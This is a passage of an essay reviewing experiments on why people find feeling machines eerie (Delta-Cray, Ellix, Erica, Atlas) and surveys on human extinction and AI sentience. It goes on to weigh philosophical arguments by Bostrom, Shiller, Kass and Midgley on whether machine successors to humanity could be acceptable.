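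The exact scores mean little, and Diel and MacDorman themselves call this kind of scoring somewhat arbitrary. They say that a face with distorted proportions could straddle the boundary between human and nonhuman, yet they don't count its eeriness in favour of either category theory. They also assume that greebles cause no category uncertainty, but someone who doesn't know what a greeble is seems to lack orientation in the way Jentsch described. Counting both results would raise the two theories' scores from three to five and from five to seven.

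The uncertainty version has difficulty explaining why photographs of people with facial disfigurement were among the eeriest, since viewers had no reason to doubt that these people were human. It has the same difficulty with Jentsch's wax figures, which are still eerie once the visitor has recognised the wax.

### From faces to minds

Little of this evidence applies directly to the Delta-Cray. People who read about it in a questionnaire don't see badly arranged features or real skin around artificial eyes. Diel and MacDorman did not test expectation mismatch, threats to identity or the attribution of minds, and they warn that people may dislike altered houses and computers with feelings for different reasons.

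The difference between uncertainty and contradiction applies to minds too. An experimenter could tell readers that none, half or all of the experts who examined a computer had concluded that it could feel. If uncertainty causes the unease, it should be greatest when the experts are evenly divided. If the contradiction causes it, unease should increase with the number of experts who say the computer can feel.

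The descriptions of the Delta-Cray and the robot Ellix presented a machine either with feelings or without them, and readers found the machine with feelings eerier. The contradiction version predicts this, but the experiments left out the middle case, where readers are unsure whether the machine has feelings, which would best test the uncertainty version. Many people are now in that middle case with chatbots, since they have no settled opinion on whether chatbots feel anything.

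The best direct support for the contradiction version of the category violation explanation is MacDorman and Entezari's finding that people who see humans and robots as mutually exclusive tend to find androids eerier. But the finding is correlational, and it concerns machines that look human rather than machines with humanlike minds.

The narrower version avoids the problem of the harmless mule by listing the boundaries that matter, but it doesn't explain why they matter. One possible reason is that people treat living and feeling things very differently from objects. They can switch off a computer without hesitating, but not if it is afraid. A machine that feels would leave them unsure how to behave even if they were sure what it was. This would explain why a feeling machine is more troubling than a phone with a camera. No experimenter using the Delta-Cray or Ellix asked people whether they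 knew how they should treat the machine.

### What people expect humans and machines to feel

Gray and Wegner attributed their results to violated expectations. They suggested that people regard feeling as essential to humans and lack of feeling as essential to machines. People treat essential qualities as fixed regardless of appearance, so a robot whose face suggests feeling conflicts with what they believe a robot is. They also cited research in which violating a very different deep-rooted expectation made people uneasy.

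Schein and Gray (2015), in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, list what people supposedly expect:

| Being | Expected to have experience? | Expected to have agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | yes | yes |
| Child or animal | yes | no |
| Robot | no | yes |

If the list is right, it explains why fear is uncanny in a computer but not in a dog, and why the computer that planned ahead caused hardly any unease. It also implies that a dog that could plan years ahead should be unsettling too.

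The entry for robots and agency is doubtful. In Gray and Wegner's side study of typical humans and computers, people rated words for agency about one point higher than words for experience for both, which puts computers at roughly 1.8 for agency and 0.8 for experience on an 11-point scale. People saw neither as typical of a computer, so a computer with self-control should have surprised them almost as much as one with fear. Gray and Wegner answered that gut expectations differ from stated ones, but the Delta-Cray experiment did not measure either kind in its participants.

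Schein and Gray tested the human half of the claim with 110 people near a New England university. Each person saw a photograph of a middle-aged man, either intact or with the eyes or nose cut out. People found the man without eyes more uncanny and less able to feel pain and fear. Ratings of the man without a nose did not differ significantly from those of the intact man, so a missing feature alone was not enough to make him seem uncanny.

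The link between missing eyes and uncanniness fell from 0.40 to 0.26 when Schein and Gray accounted for how little the man seemed able to feel. Perceived lack of feeling could therefore explain about a third of the effect. This part of the evidence is a correlation, as with the robot Kaspar. The measure of uncanniness also included the word "disgusting", which people might apply to a mutilated face without thinking about minds.

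Schein and Gray also predict that the uncanny valley should affect people with autism less, because they tend to pay less attention to eyes and see minds differently. They cite a pilot study in which most people found robots less attractive as they became more human, while people with autism found humanlike robots more attractive. But a preference for humanlike robots could have other causes, and finding a robot unattractive is not the same as finding it eerie.

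Humans who seem unable to feel also seem eerie, which favours both explanations in this section over distinctiveness threat. Such a person breaks an expectation and combines a human body with a lack of feeling that people associate with machines, but does not take anything away from what makes humans special. An explanation of this eeriness based on threatened identity would have to differ from the one for the Delta-Cray.

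### How much surprise a feeling machine causes

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on a broken expectation. If someone thought beforehand that an event had probability *p*, the surprise when it happens is

$$S = -\log_2 p.$$

Surprise can be measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. If a person thinks there is a 3% chance that a machine can feel, then becomes convinced that it can, her surprise is about 5 bits, the same as for five heads in a row. If she had thought the chance was 50%, her surprise would be only 1 bit.

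The table compares this surprise with the entropy used for the blended faces. All the probabilities are invented.

| Chance given beforehand that the machine feels | Uncertainty beforehand (bits) | Surprise on learning that it does (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Someone who sees only a 3% chance that a machine has a humanlike mind is hardly uncertain, so learning that it has one surprises her greatly. If Jentsch is right, someone who puts the chance at 50% should be the most uneasy while the question stays open. If Gray and Wegner are right, the person at 3% should be the most uneasy once she learns the answer. Researchers could compare these predictions by asking people to estimate the probability before they read about the machine.

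Surprise can't be the whole cause of unease, because many surprises are welcome. Winning a lottery at odds of one in 14 million carries about 24 bits of surprise, and the winner is delighted. A feeling computer may break a deep belief about how the world works, which a lottery win does not, but this difference doesn't seem enough to explain the unease, because scientific discoveries can also overturn deep beliefs and still thrill people.

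Pictures raise the same difficulty, because people sometimes like a face better when it departs from what is normal. Diel and MacDorman point out that make-up strongly increases women's attractiveness even though it makes parts of the face look less realistic than the rest. Slightly enlarged eyes can also increase attractiveness.

Jentsch thought that puzzlement turns into admiration when people can see the value of what puzzles them. He observed that people admire a brilliant surgeon or musician even when they can't understand how the feat is possible, but react differently to a performer who swallows bricks or has himself buried alive. His idea fits the finding by Appel and colleagues that a robot's feelings made less difference to its eeriness when the robot worked in nursing, where feelings have an obvious use.

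The expectation explanation therefore needs something besides surprise to make the response negative. People may see no point in the machine's feelings, not know how to treat it, or think it may be dangerous. If the additional factor is a threat to human identity, expectation mismatch and distinctiveness threat are compatible explanations. Surprise would affect how strongly people react, and the threat would explain why they dislike what they have learned.

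### Whether the aversion changes when expectations do

A clear advantage of the expectation explanation is that it predicts when the aversion should fade. Schein and Gray propose that robots would stop being uncanny if people came to believe that robots can feel. In the invented example, a person who raised their probability that a robot can feel from 3% to 50% would go from about 5 bits of surprise to 1.

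Children provide one test, since they have had less time to learn what machines can do. In the title of their 2019 study, Brink, Gray and Wellman state that these feelings "are acquired in childhood". Grundke, Stein and Appel report in *Mind-Reading Machines* (2022) that by the age of nine, how scary the children found robots depended on whether they saw a humanlike mind in them. If children acquire the response, it is unlikely to be a fixed reaction to any machine that seems to have a mind.

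But by the age of nine, children have also watched films about dangerous robots, and they may have started to think of humans as special, which would also fit the distinctiveness threat explanation. Diel and MacDorman cite studies that found an uncanny valley of appearance in infants and monkeys. Infants are unlikely to have firm beliefs about what machines can feel, so at least part of the response to faces must have another cause.

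In the 2024 experiments, adults who readily see human qualities in objects reacted somewhat less to Ellix's mind. They may have been less surprised by it. This fits the expectation explanation, although the researchers did not ask participants how surprised they were.

Repeated contact is a more direct test, and *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* cites findings that it reduced the eeriness people initially felt. Jentsch had noticed something similar in people who regularly work with corpses or people with severe mental illness. Gray and Wegner left open whether contact with sociable robots would reduce the uncanny valley in the same way.

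If unease fell after repeated contact, people's expectations could have changed, or people could have got used to a feeling machine, as they do to a bad smell, while still believing that machines by definition cannot feel. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask participants before and after contact how likely they think it is that machines can feel, and see whether those whose answers change the most also lose the most unease.

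Contact with chatbots might even have the opposite effect on expectations. A person who talks to a companion chatbot every evening will come to expect it to talk about its feelings. She may also conclude that such talk isn't evidence of feeling and that no machine feels anything. If her estimate of the chance that a machine can feel falls from 3% to 1%, becoming convinced that one really was in pain would cause 6.6 bits of surprise instead of 5. So if expectation mismatch explains the aversion, regular users could become more relaxed about machines that claim to feel, but more disturbed if they believed such a claim.

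Familiarity in society at large doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Gnambs and Appel (2019) found in repeated surveys that Europeans' attitudes to robots had become more negative as robots spread. These attitudes include worries about jobs and safety, though, so they are weak evidence of how robots make people feel.

### Robots that read minds

People may be unsettled by a machine's ability to read their minds, as well as by the mind they see in it. Grundke, Stein and Appel tested this with descriptions of a robot named Ellix, a name they reused for the feeling robot in 2024. This earlier Ellix had no thoughts or feelings of its own. It used cameras, sensors and psychological knowledge to detect people's thoughts in one version and their feelings in another.

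The first experiment had 335 American participants and included a third version in which Ellix was a tool for daily life. The second had 536 participants and left out the tool version. The ratings in the table are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Detects thoughts | Detects emotions | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unease, first experiment | 4.01 | 3.37 | 3.50 |
| Unease, second experiment | 4.08 | 3.38 | not included |
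| Concerns about human identity, first experiment | 3.05 | 2.73 | 3.00 |

In two preregistered experiments, readers found the robot that detected thoughts eerier than the one that detected emotions, by a modest 0.35 and 0.37 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a random reader of the thought version would be more uneasy than a random reader of the emotion version about 60% of the time. Grundke and colleagues excluded 39 people who confused the two robots in the first experiment, and put the difference in bold in the second.

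People find machines that read thoughts eerier than machines that read emotions, but when machines have minds of their own, people find feeling eerier than thinking. Grundke and colleagues explain the unease about thought-reading by a lack of control. People are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to hide them when necessary, but they have no practice at hiding their thoughts. Someone who could read those thoughts might use them in a job interview or a trial.

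Intrusion is a plausible reason for the aversion, but the experiments don't rule out surprise. Many people know about software that recognises facial expressions, while a machine that reads thoughts still sounds like science fiction. Grundke and colleagues also mention unfamiliarity as part of the explanation. An experiment could separate the two by telling some participants that the robot reads thoughts only with permission and deletes them immediately, which would make the ability less intrusive but just as surprising.

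The tool version caused more unease than the tool in the 2024 experiments, averaging 3.50 versus 2.40 among Americans, which hints that intrusion matters. The earlier tool also observed people's eyes, faces, voices and posture, though it drew no conclusions about their minds, and some readers may have disliked being watched. The samples came from different survey platforms, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

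Concerns about human identity did not differ significantly between the three versions, even though the thought-reading robot was eerier, so the identity ratings do not support distinctiveness threat. However, the measure also included the statement that the robot would soon dominate humans, so it did not capture identity concerns alone, and it could have missed small differences. Still, humans can't read thoughts directly, so a machine that does must be uncanny for some reason other than being too much like a human.

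In a study by Kang and Sundar (2019), which Grundke and colleagues cite, a robot responded to human sarcasm. People rated the robot more negatively when it understood the sarcasm than when it missed it. They may have expected a robot to miss it, or disliked a machine that could tell what they really meant, or felt that understanding irony should be left to humans. The result fits all three explanations. This ambiguity is common in the field because researchers often vary a machine's abilities without varying what people expect or value.

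### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations would be easier to tell apart if machines with feelings became familiar, or if a machine felt something unlike any human feeling, such as pleasure at changes in a magnetic field. It would also help if a machine excelled at something people don't much value in themselves, such as enjoying smells.

| Situation | Category violation | Expectation mismatch | Distinctiveness threat |
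|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling machines become familiar | unease continues until people stop treating machines and feeling beings as separate categories | unease fades as people come to expect machines to feel | unease continues while people value feeling as uniquely human |
| A machine feels in a nonhuman way | about as much unease as for human feelings, because it is still a machine that feels | at least as much unease, because few people would expect it | less unease, because human feelings remain unique |
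| A machine excels at a trait people don't prize | unease if they think only living things have the trait | unease if the ability is unexpected | little unease |

Researchers have tested only parts of the table. For the first row, the findings on repeated exposure favour expectation mismatch, but they may reflect simple habituation. Experiments on familiarity also have to use machines that merely look or sound as if they feel.

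The experiments with the Delta-Cray and Ellix don't test the second row, because they described hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, which humans also feel. The thought-reading robot comes closest, since humans lack its ability and it was eerier without raising more concern about identity, but it only detected thoughts and had no feelings. Describing a computer with an alien kind of pleasure would be a better test and easy to do. A supporter of distinctiveness threat could still say that people prize feeling of any kind, so the experimenters would need to ask participants beforehand which feelings they regard as special to humans.

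The planning computer unsettled people much less than the feeling one, but this doesn't test the third row because all three explanations can account for it. People may not think of planning as something only living things do, may already expect it from computers, or may value it less than feeling. Enjoying smells would be a better test, since people probably don't expect it of a computer and few would name it as what makes humans special. If a computer that enjoyed the smell of coffee were as eerie as one that felt fear, a threat to human distinctiveness would be a poor explanation for both.

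## From unease at a feeling robot to judgements about machine successors

Threatened identity, mixed categories and broken expectations are proposed causes of the unease people feel about one machine. Participants in the Ellix experiments rated their unease but didn't say whether Ellix ought to exist. Judging whether a civilisation of machines could acceptably follow ours means considering a whole population over a very long time, and what happens to the people it replaces.

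The alternatives also differ. The experiments compare a machine that feels with one that doesn't, while someone judging a succession has to compare a machine civilisation with a human one or with an uninhabited Earth. A person could find Ellix creepy and still prefer an Earth full of such robots to an empty one.

No published study appears to have measured both unease at a feeling robot and judgements about machine successors in the same people, so nobody knows how closely the two are linked. The nearest evidence comes from research on human extinction and on attitudes to machines that might be conscious.

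### How people judge the end of humanity

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. In a larger experiment in Britain, they asked participants to rank three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst.

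Schubert and colleagues asked those participants whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so people who mainly mind the deaths should choose it. But survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, so people who mainly mind losing humanity's future should choose the second.

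The table shows how many people thought the last 20% mattered more, in Britain and in a later American sample.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
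| People die, and any survivors' descendants would have a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version is the most like a peaceful succession, since humanity ends without anyone being killed. More British participants cared about the ending itself when there were no killings, although the increase among Americans was not quite statistically significant. The description of a wonderful future had a much larger effect. People's answers about succession would probably also depend heavily on how they imagined the machines' future and the human future it replaced.

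None of these versions had machines replacing humanity. The description of the wonderful future also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which machine successors might preserve.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found similar opinions in the United States and China. In three samples, 66–70% of people thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 6–9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

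Machines that continued human science would preserve some of that progress, and a gradual succession need not hurt anyone. But participants on average thought extinction would be bad even if it was painless. It is also unclear whether they would count machines among the future generations they felt a duty to protect.

Polls about AI mostly ask whether people are worried. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about this in the summer of 2025, although 28% were only "somewhat" concerned. The poll is a poor guide to opinions about succession, because AI could dominate humans but leave them alive and miserable, or replace them with their consent. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critic's account, describes a group in Silicon Valley who would think it good if intelligent machines took over and humanity stopped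 existing.

### Whether people want machines that feel

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which a system can perceive things or feel, for example, pleasure and pain. The public's median estimates were a 5% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience and a 60% chance that they would by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1% and 70%.

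| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree, disagree | AI researchers: agree, disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41%, 31% | 17%, 59% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59%, 14% | 46%, 25% |

Some people may oppose building machines that feel because they expect them to be dangerous, but the survey had no question about reasons. Someone could hold that belief about consequences without finding the machines at all creepy.

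A capacity for pleasure and pain doesn't obviously make a machine more dangerous, but *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), suggests that people assume a machine with feelings would also act for itself. In one of their experiments, 256 Americans read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Some read that it had sensations and moods, and others that it had neither. The description left out whether Corion could act independently, but the first group rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. They also thought AI in general was more harmful.

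Pauketat and colleagues then specified both traits, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In experiments with 741 and 1,451 people, autonomy made AI seem more harmful, but sentience made no clear difference. The effect of autonomy was small (Cohen's *d* was about 0.24 in the smaller experiment and 0.11 in the larger one). The larger experiment ruled out an effect of sentience much larger than 0.17 in either direction. People who call feeling machines dangerous may therefore mostly be thinking of machines that also make their own decisions.

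Corion's feelings made people somewhat more willing to treat AI with respect and fairness. They had no consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI, which rose in the experiment on feelings alone, fell in the experiment with 741 people and did not change in the largest one. Pauketat and colleagues did not measure eeriness or ask about succession, but their results show that people can come to see one machine differently without changing which AI policies they support.

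### Robots that nobody could tell from humans

If an experimenter described a civilisation of conscious machines, people might not believe that the machines were conscious. *Anti Robot Speciesism* reports six experiments on imaginary robots that look and behave exactly like humans. In one, 301 people saw a photograph of a pharmacy worker. Some read that she was human, and others that she was an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated her 8.60 for having consciousness and a soul, while the second rated her 1.68. The first group also expected to be much more comfortable shopping at her pharmacy (9.11 against 5.35).

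In any future survey about succession, a respondent who reads that the machines are conscious may still privately think they have no inner experience, and reject them for that reason.

People may also adjust their beliefs about a robot's mind to suit how they want to use it. In another experiment in the series, some participants read that humanlike robots would work in radioactive mines until the damage killed them. They rated the robots' ability to comprehend harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 among people who read nothing about mines. Their moral concern for the robots was also lower, at 35 compared with 51. The researchers suggest that people feel uncomfortable about exploiting a being that understands what is happening to it, and reduce the discomfort by denying that it understands. People deciding whether machines deserve a future of their own might be tempted to do the same.

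In the experiment most relevant to the uncanny valley of mind, half of the 200 participants watched a professor argue that robots could have a conscious mind, and the other half watched him argue that they couldn't. Everyone then saw a picture of Erica, a robot built to look like a woman. The ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Robots can't be conscious | Robots can be conscious |
|---|---|---|
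| Comfort in a shop with this kind of robot | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Blurring of the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 |

People who heard that robots could be conscious felt more comfortable with Erica, contrary to what the Delta-Cray experiment would suggest. They also thought that robots like her blurred the line between humans and machines more. People can evidently feel more comfortable with a robot while also seeing a greater threat to human distinctiveness, at least when they are imagining a visit to a shop.

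However, before rating the robot, all participants had to write down why the professor was probably right, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. "A conscious mind" is also vaguer than hunger and fear, and may have made people think of a robot that would understand them.

Only one experiment in the series comes close to measuring a moral view and a reaction to a particular machine in the same people. The researchers asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Two days later, 610 of them rated a shop worker. The 65% who gave robots the least moral weight preferred a human worker to an identical-looking robot, while the other 35% showed no clear preference. But people who first thought the worker was human, then learned that it was a robot, rated it poorly whatever their moral views. The link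 between moral views and reactions is therefore uncertain, and judging how much robots count morally is different from judging whether they could acceptably replace us.

### A robot knocked down with a stick

A machine's feelings can also make people sympathise with it. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) tested whether sympathy could overcome the aversion to a robot with a mind. They showed people videos of Atlas, a faceless humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In some videos it went about its work, and in others a man interfered and knocked it over with a stick.

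The 559 participants in the first experiment read beforehand either that Atlas could think and feel or that it was a simple tool. In the second, a narrator gave 396 participants this information during the video. In both, people felt more empathy for the robot when they saw it harmed. On a scale from 1 to 5, empathy rose from 2.35 to 3.45 in the first experiment but only from 2.23 to 2.55 in the second.

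Harming the robot had a much smaller effect on how likable people found it. Likeability rose by 0.14 points in the first experiment and fell by a non-significant 0.14 in the second. Grundke and colleagues estimated that empathy raised likeability by 0.40 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second, so something else about the scene must have lowered it by about 0.26 points in both. They suggest this was because a robot on the floor looks bad at its job. The estimate for empathy rests on a correlation, though, so people may instead have felt sorrier for Atlas because they already liked it.

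The sympathy didn't have to overcome an aversion, because describing the robot as having a mind didn't affect its likeability in the first experiment and slightly increased it in the second, from 3.38 to 3.61. People in the second experiment also felt more empathy for the robot when it was said to have a mind, whether or not anyone had harmed it. Atlas doesn't look as if it could feel, and likeability isn't the same as eeriness, so the results don't refute the experiments with written descriptions. But they show that people can respond to a machine's supposed feelings with concern for it.

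### A civilisation with nobody in it

Philosophers who discuss machine successors usually treat feeling as the trait that would make them worth having. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society more complex than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious. He compared it to a Disneyland without children, because nobody would be there to benefit from its economic and technological marvels.

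If only conscious beings can be well or badly off, nothing that happens in this society is good or bad for anyone in it. Some philosophers think a being with goals could have interests even if it felt nothing, and they would see more value in such a society. But many people who would happily hand civilisation on to machines would regard such a society as a disaster, because nobody would be left to enjoy it.

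Derek Shiller went much further than saying that a succession could be acceptable. In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), he argued that we should bring about our own extinction if we could replace ourselves with artificial beings whose lives were better. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
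2. We will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
3. Those beings could have much better lives than humans if they had the planet's resources.
4. We therefore have a strong moral reason to let them replace us.

The condition that the harm be small rules out a violent takeover, since being killed is a serious harm. Even a peaceful ending might be harmful if the last generation of humans lived in grief or without purpose. A critic can also deny that happier beings make a world better if nobody who would otherwise have existed is better off. Ordinary opinion doesn't clearly favour Shiller on this point. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint.

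Shiller's argument also depends on the artificial beings having feelings, and it may be hard to know whether they do. Suppose that a human future would be worth *H*, and that the artificial one would be worth *G* if its inhabitants could feel and nothing if they couldn't. If *p* is the chance that they could feel, replacement has the higher expected value only when

$$pG > H.$$

If the chance is 25%, the artificial future would have to be more than four times as good as the human one. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median respondent in each group thought there was a 60% chance that we would be able to tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

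### Four possible successors

Gray and Wegner's readers were most uneasy about a machine's capacity to feel, the trait that Bostrom and Shiller care most about. Imagining four civilisations shows how far the readers' unease conflicts with Bostrom and Shiller's concern.

- **Feeling, with agency.** Its members make plans, build cities and enjoy or suffer their lives.
- **Feeling, without agency.** Billions of minds have sensations and moods but can't plan or act, and automatic machinery keeps them running.
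- **Unfeeling, with agency.** This is Bostrom's society, which pursues science and trade without anyone being conscious.
- **Unfeeling, without agency.** Machines go on carrying out the last instructions that humans left them.

The value of each civilisation to its members, on the simplest view that counts only conscious welfare, is

$$V = N\bar{w},$$

where *N* is the number of beings who can feel and $\bar{w}$ is the average welfare of a life, which is negative if the life contains more bad than good. The two unfeeling civilisations have an *N* of zero, so they are worth nothing on this view, however impressive their science.

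The table lists this value next to the eeriness expected from the description studies and the effect on perceived harm in the Corion experiments. The last two come from ratings people made after reading about a single machine, so applying them to civilisations is a guess.

| Successor | Expected eeriness | Perceived harm | Value if feeling lives are good | Value if feeling lives are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
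| Feeling, with agency | high | raised | positive | negative |
| Feeling, without agency | high | not raised | positive | negative |
| Unfeeling, with agency | lower | raised | zero | zero |
| Unfeeling, without agency | lowest | not raised | zero | zero |

On this view, agency has no value of its own, but it would probably affect how well beings that feel live. Those that can also plan and act can do something about what hurts them, while minds that can only feel depend entirely on the machinery around them and might suffer for centuries if it went wrong.

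If the feeling beings have good lives, the successors that people would probably find eeriest are also the most valuable. The instructions that run on with nobody there would disturb people least, although nobody would gain anything from them. This suggests an argument that the aversion points the wrong way:

1. People are more averse to machines that feel than to machines that don't.
2. A civilisation of machines that feel would be better than one of machines that don't.
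3. People are therefore more averse to the better successors.

The argument fails if the machines have bad lives. A civilisation full of suffering is worse than one without feeling, so people averse to feeling machines would then rank the two correctly. The experiments varied whether a machine could feel but never how well its life went, so they can't show that the aversion leads people to favour worse successors. That would require evidence that people recoil more from acceptable successors than from unacceptable ones.

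### Whether unease was ever a ranking

Even if the machines had good lives, the argument would still confuse unease about a machine with a low rating of a civilisation. A person can be unnerved by the thought of open-heart surgery and still think the surgery is excellent. Nobody asked the people who read about the Delta-Cray which computer would make the world better, so their unease can't be a mistaken answer to that question.

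The little evidence available supports distinguishing unease from judgement. After the professor's video and the picture of Erica, participants chose which of two organisations the researchers would send a dollar to on their behalf. Supposedly, one promoted humanlike robots and the other worked to prevent them. Of the people who heard that robots could be conscious, 50% chose the organisation in favour, compared with 40% of the others. The first group was clearly more comfortable with robots, but the difference in choices was not statistically significant. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, so comfort may still have affected some choices.

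This objection also applies to people who cite the aversion as a reason to reject machine successors. If the aversion was never a ranking of civilisations, it can't be used to place civilisations of feeling machines last.

A defender of the aversion could reply that people are uneasy about creating a being that might suffer. This would be a sensible response to the descriptions, because the Delta-Cray could feel hunger and fear but had no stated pleasures. People might also foresee that they would have obligations to a feeling machine and could no longer switch it off or replace it without hesitation.

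If the unease is worry about suffering, it would be relevant to succession, because it would be a response to the chance that $\bar{w}$ is negative. It would be a reason to take great care over what kind of lives the machines had, rather than to prefer a civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Worry about machines' claims on us matters mainly while humans and machines live together, since the claims would burden nobody once no humans remained.

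But "creeped out" is an odd way to express concern for someone's welfare, and people who felt concern for Atlas tended to like it more. Researchers could test whether worry about suffering causes the unease by describing one machine that feels only contentment and another that feels only pain. If it does, the contented machine should cause hardly any unease.

People may also reject both kinds of successor for different reasons, finding feeling machines uncanny and unfeeling ones pointless. Eeriness ratings would record only their objection to the feeling machines, so they would seem to prefer the unfeeling ones. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people how uneasy each of the four machines made them, and then have them rank the four civilisations alongside a human future and an empty Earth. Anyone who found the feeling machines creepiest but still ranked their civilisation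 above those of the unfeeling machines would not have been misled by unease about which successor is better.

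## Whether the aversion is evidence that machine successors would be unacceptable

If people find a machine with feelings creepy, their reaction could be evidence against it as a successor, even though they haven't ranked it below other possible successors. The reaction would then be a reason to look for something wrong with the machine. Philosophers disagree about whether people should trust strong negative feelings in this way. They mostly wrote about disgust at cloning, genetic engineering and sexual practices, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to machine successors.

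### Repugnance as a kind of wisdom

The best-known argument for trusting such feelings came after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued for a ban on human cloning, partly because the idea horrifies people. He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

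Leon Kass's examples of horrifying acts include incest between father and daughter, eating human flesh and mutilating a corpse. He doubts that anyone can give an argument that does justice to the horror of these acts, but he doesn't think this makes the horror less trustworthy. He puts human cloning in the same category. He argues that widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, so the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

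Kass did not write about robots or ratings of eeriness. An argument about succession modelled on his would run:

1. Widespread repugnance at a practice is evidence that it is wrong, unless someone can explain the repugnance away.
2. People widely feel repugnance at the idea of machines succeeding humanity.
3. There is therefore evidence that it would be wrong, and anyone who favours it has to explain the repugnance away.

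Nobody has shown that the second premise is true. The average reader of the Ellix descriptions felt mild or moderate unease about one robot, which is very different from horror at the end of human civilisation.

Kass supports the first premise with acts that nearly everyone already condemns, but to know how much to trust repugnance, we would also have to count the harmless practices that have repelled people. Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, notes that sceptics about disgust cite interracial marriage and gay sex as examples.

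Kass also says that cloning doesn't repel people merely because it is strange or new. But if expectation mismatch explains the aversion to feeling machines, these machines unsettle people in large part because they are strange. Then even someone who accepts his view of cloning should hesitate to extend it to machines.

Kass does go on to explain part of the horror. He objects that a clone would have a confused sense of identity, that cloning would turn having children into manufacturing them, and that it would give the makers despotic power over the people they made. The last two objections would apply at least as strongly to machines, whose designers could choose their minds as well as their bodies. But people can assess these objections without knowing whether anyone finds the machines eerie. Kass also does not object to being replaced as such, since he thinks that having a child already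 means accepting one's own death and replacement.

### The feeling as a reason to look for reasons

Mary Midgley made a more modest claim in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000). She argued that the "yuk factor", the gut sense that something is repugnant, sometimes rests on legitimate objections that people haven't yet put into words. With time they can state these objections, weigh them, and accept or reject them, so they shouldn't dismiss the response at the start as "mere feeling".

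Midgley thought that feelings contain thoughts, often half-formed ones. A good example is the disgust that Montaigne and a few others expressed at judicial torture in the sixteenth century, when most people took it for granted. Others listened because the indignation was so strong, and a humane movement worked out the arguments and became a political force only later. Waiting for a complete theory of why cruelty is wrong might have delayed the movement for a long time.

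She also accepted that the feeling can be misplaced. Disgust can come from a chance association, unfamiliarity, or a purely physical revulsion, such as some people's horror of cats. The only way to tell whether it is misplaced is to look for the thought behind it.

Midgley thought people were objecting to the enormous scale and speed of biotechnology, and to the idea that species have no real boundaries. She pointed out that minotaurs, chimeras and most other mixed creatures in myth stand for a threatening disorder. This is close to the category violation explanation of why feeling machines are eerie. Gonzalez-Arnal disagrees with her in *Are chimeras ‘natural’?*, and argues that the "yuk" people feel at chimeras should have no place in moral evaluation, because chimeras aren't unnatural according to current evolutionary theory.

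The difference between Kass and Midgley matters most when people look for reasons for their repugnance and find none. Kass would still count it as evidence, since he thinks reason can't fully express it, while Midgley would say people may dismiss it. Her view is easier to apply to machine successors because it doesn't depend on how strong the feeling is or whether it is disgust. People who are uneasy about machines that feel should ask what could be wrong with them, including whether the machines would suffer or be dangerous and what would happen to the remaining humans. The answers, rather than the unease, will then support or undermine the case against succession.

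### Disgust and false alarms

In a 2004 book that Fischer quotes, Martha Nussbaum called disgust "especially likely to be normatively distorted" and thought it irrational to use it as a guide to wrongdoing in any area. Sceptics also point out that the Nazis and other perpetrators of genocide used the language of repugnance to help justify it.

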